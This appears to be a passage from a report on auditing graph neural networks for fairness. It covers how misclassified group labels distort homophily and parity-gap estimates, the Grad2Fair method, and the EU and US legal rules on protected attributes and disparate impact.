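Completely separating the people in the training and test data is difficult. With a two-layer GNN, the representations of two people four steps apart can both draw on the same person's features, and in most social networks nearly everyone is that close. A workable compromise is to hold out whole communities, such as colleges or towns, for testing, and to drop from the training data anyone who is connected to, or shares a friend with, someone in the test data.

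Testing on a separate network is stricter than testing within the same one. Song and Palanisamy's method did clearly worse when they trained it on one Pokec province and tested it on another. Some of that drop may reflect differences between the provinces, so an auditor should report the results of both kinds of test.

### When guesses replace the missing attribute

Researchers often use a classifier to guess missing attributes from names, photos or posts. On a graph, mistakes in these guesses tend to cluster, because friends resemble each other in ways the classifier doesn't capture. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the name Leslie. A classifier may treat it as a woman's name because most Leslies are women, even in a community where most Leslies are men.

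They used simulations to test how such mistakes affect estimates of homophily, defined as the average share of a group member's friends who are in the same group. Each network had 4,000 people, some with very many ties. A person's chance of being in group A depended on their own value of a feature and on the highest value among their friends. The researchers revealed group membership for 20% of people and trained logistic regressions to estimate everyone's probability of being in A. They multiplied two friends' probabilities to estimate the chance that both were in A.

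| Information given to the classifier | Average error in estimated homophily |
|---|---|
| Person's own feature | −17.6% |
| Own feature and number of friends | −3.2% |
| Features and numbers of friends of both people in a tie | +0.8% |

The classifiers predicted individuals' groups almost equally well, with average AUCs between 0.846 and 0.853. But the true homophily was 59%, and an error of −17.6% would make it look like 49%. Since about half of all people were in group A, an analyst would conclude there was no homophily.

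Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the classifier's errors for two friends are unrelated. If it underestimates or overestimates both friends' chances of being in A, it misses some of the similarity between them. But in a simulation where the errors were related to people's number of ties, the classifier that used only the person's own feature overstated homophily by 11.4%.

These networks were artificial, so the exact errors may not apply elsewhere. But the classifiers' accuracy was about 77%, close to the median of 81% that Berry and colleagues cite for studies predicting race or ethnicity on social media.

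One recommended check uses pairs of friends whose groups are both known. The analyst hides some pairs, predicts them from the rest, and adds up the errors, giving less weight to pairs that involve someone with many friends. A total far from zero suggests a problem, but a total near zero doesn't rule one out, especially if the known pairs aren't a random sample. In one simulation with a non-random sample, a model that predicted pairs directly overstated homophily by 62%.

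### How guessed groups can hide a parity gap

The same kind of clustering can hide unequal decisions. Suppose 30 of the lender's 100 female applicants come from the same country and mostly know one another. A name classifier labels all 30 as men and labels everyone else correctly. The lender's GNN averages over friends, many of whom have short credit histories, and approves only three of the 30.

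| Group | People | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| The 30 women | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Other women | 70 | 33 | 47% |
| Guessed to be men | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Guessed to be women | 70 | 33 | 47% |

The guesses are right for 85% of applicants, but the measured gap is only 1.3 points, while the true gap is 24. If the classifier had instead mislabelled 30 women at random, the measured gap would have been about 18 points. How far to trust the measured gap therefore depends on whether the classifier's mistakes are related to the model's decisions, which its accuracy doesn't show.

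Guessing gender from friends can instead exaggerate the gap in approval rates. Suppose 80% of men and 80% of women have mostly friends of their own gender, and a model approves 60% of people with mostly male friends and 36% of those with mostly female friends, whatever their own gender. The true gap between men and women is 14.4 points, but an auditor who guesses each person's gender from the majority of their friends would measure 24 points.

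### Training a fairer model without known groups

Some methods try to reduce unfairness without knowing or guessing anyone's group. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, use the mistakes of an ordinary GNN. For each person the GNN misclassifies, they calculate a gradient, which measures how strongly small changes in the person's features would change the model's error. On the German dataset, these gradients differed clearly between the two groups. On Pokec-z, they overlapped completely, so the method first exaggerates the model's bias:

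1. Train a GNN briefly on everyone, then continue with only the half of the training data on which it is most confident. This is meant to make it rely on patterns that work for the majority.
2. Find the people it misclassifies and rescale the size of their gradients to run from 0 to 1. Call the result *k*.
3. Train a new GNN in which each of these people counts 1 + λ*k* times and everyone else counts once.

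With λ = 10, the misclassified person with the largest gradient counts 11 times as much as someone the first GNN classified correctly. Zhu and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 20. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary GNN.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 73.8 → 75.0 | 11.9 → 4.7 | 9.4 → 3.6 |
| Credit, GIN | 74.6 → 74.8 | 11.3 → 4.9 | 8.8 → 2.5 |
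| Pokec-n, GCN | 68.6 → 67.2 | 2.8 → 0.9 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 68.3 → 66.7 | 3.6 → 1.6 | 4.8 → 1.7 |

Grad2Fair reduced both gaps in all four cases, while accuracy on the Pokec networks fell by between one and two points. The Credit result for the GCN is less reliable than it looks, because the parity gap had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over five runs, almost as large as the average gap. The reported accuracy and F1 scores also imply that the share of people who got the common label rose from about 69% to about 80%, which tends to shrink the gap by itself.

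For comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested Fairwos, an earlier method that trains on guessed groups. With a GIN on Pokec-z, Fairwos had an average parity gap of 6.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary model, but its results varied greatly between runs.

The explanation for why Grad2Fair works is less convincing than the results. The proofs assume that the most confident predictions come overwhelmingly from the majority group and that minority members get much larger weights, which is most of what needs to be proved. The reported results for Credit and Pokec-n also come from runs without the stage that exaggerates bias. On Credit, leaving it out improved both accuracy and fairness.

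Zhu and colleagues also propose GradDist, a measure of bias that requires no group labels. To calculate it, they find the two highest peaks in the distribution of misclassified people's gradients and divide the distance between the peaks by the full range. In three families of artificial networks, GradDist's correlation with the amount of built-in bias was between 0.87 and 0.90. They did not validate it on real data.

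GradDist cannot show that a model treats men and women equally, because nothing links the two peaks to gender. The peaks could instead separate rich from poor, or people with positive labels from people with negative ones. The measure also assumes exactly two groups. The researchers needed to know the true groups in their test data to show that Grad2Fair worked. A company without that information could not tell whether its own gap had shrunk, or which value of λ to choose.

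### What European law covers

Companies sometimes lack an attribute because the law restricts collecting it. EU data protection law specially protects data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other characteristics. Gender and age are not among them, so companies can collect them for testing under the ordinary rules.

In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists further conditions: synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and the company must limit reuse of the data, secure it, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Article 4a also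 extends the permission to other providers and to companies that use AI systems.

A company testing for leakage has a good argument that synthetic data would not be enough, because the test depends on how an attribute relates to real friendships. It is less clear that a lender could justify collecting the ethnicity of an applicant's friends. The duty to delete the data could also make the test harder to repeat as the network changes. Permission to process an attribute doesn't help if people decline to disclose it.

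A dataset can still fall under these rules after a protected attribute is removed. In Case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, for publication online. The court held that publishing the name counts as processing specially protected data because readers can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

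A tie to a named partner is an edge in a graph, so the ruling is directly relevant to network data. But it concerned publication and an inference that is usually correct. It did not decide how reliable an inference must be when a model draws it from many friendships, as in the MIT study, where most of the men labelled gay would have been straight. Guessing people's ethnicity for a bias test probably falls under the rules too, because each guess is information about a person's ethnicity.

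In another ruling, Case C-83/14 (2015), the court held that EU law on ethnic discrimination can also protect people outside the targeted group who suffer the same disadvantage. An electricity company had placed its meters six to seven metres high in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but below two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read hers.

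A loan applicant rejected because most of her friends are Roma could make a similar argument. But the meters affected everyone in one district, while a GNN can treat each resident differently depending on their friends, so a common disadvantage may be harder to identify. The ruling also interprets a directive on racial and ethnic origin, so it does not settle the question for gender or age.

### What the US credit rule covers

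US credit law addresses friends and associates more explicitly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.2*, applies the ban on discrimination to the characteristics of people an applicant associates with. A lender may not reject Ana because she does business with members of a certain religion, or because of the race of people who live near the house she wants to buy.

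However, Regulation B stopped covering disparate impact on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect. A neutral criterion that acts as a proxy now violates the regulation only if the lender designed or used it to favour or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A GNN can penalise applicants for having female friends without anyone intending it, so finding a leak and a large parity gap would not be enough to show a violation.

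This could change, because the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in May 2026, arguing that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 does allow disparate-impact claims.

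Regulation B lets lenders collect some otherwise forbidden information to test their own compliance, but not use it to decide who gets credit. A lender could therefore use the answers of applicants who volunteer their race to test a GNN for the leak, but not to make predictions, which rules out FairProp.
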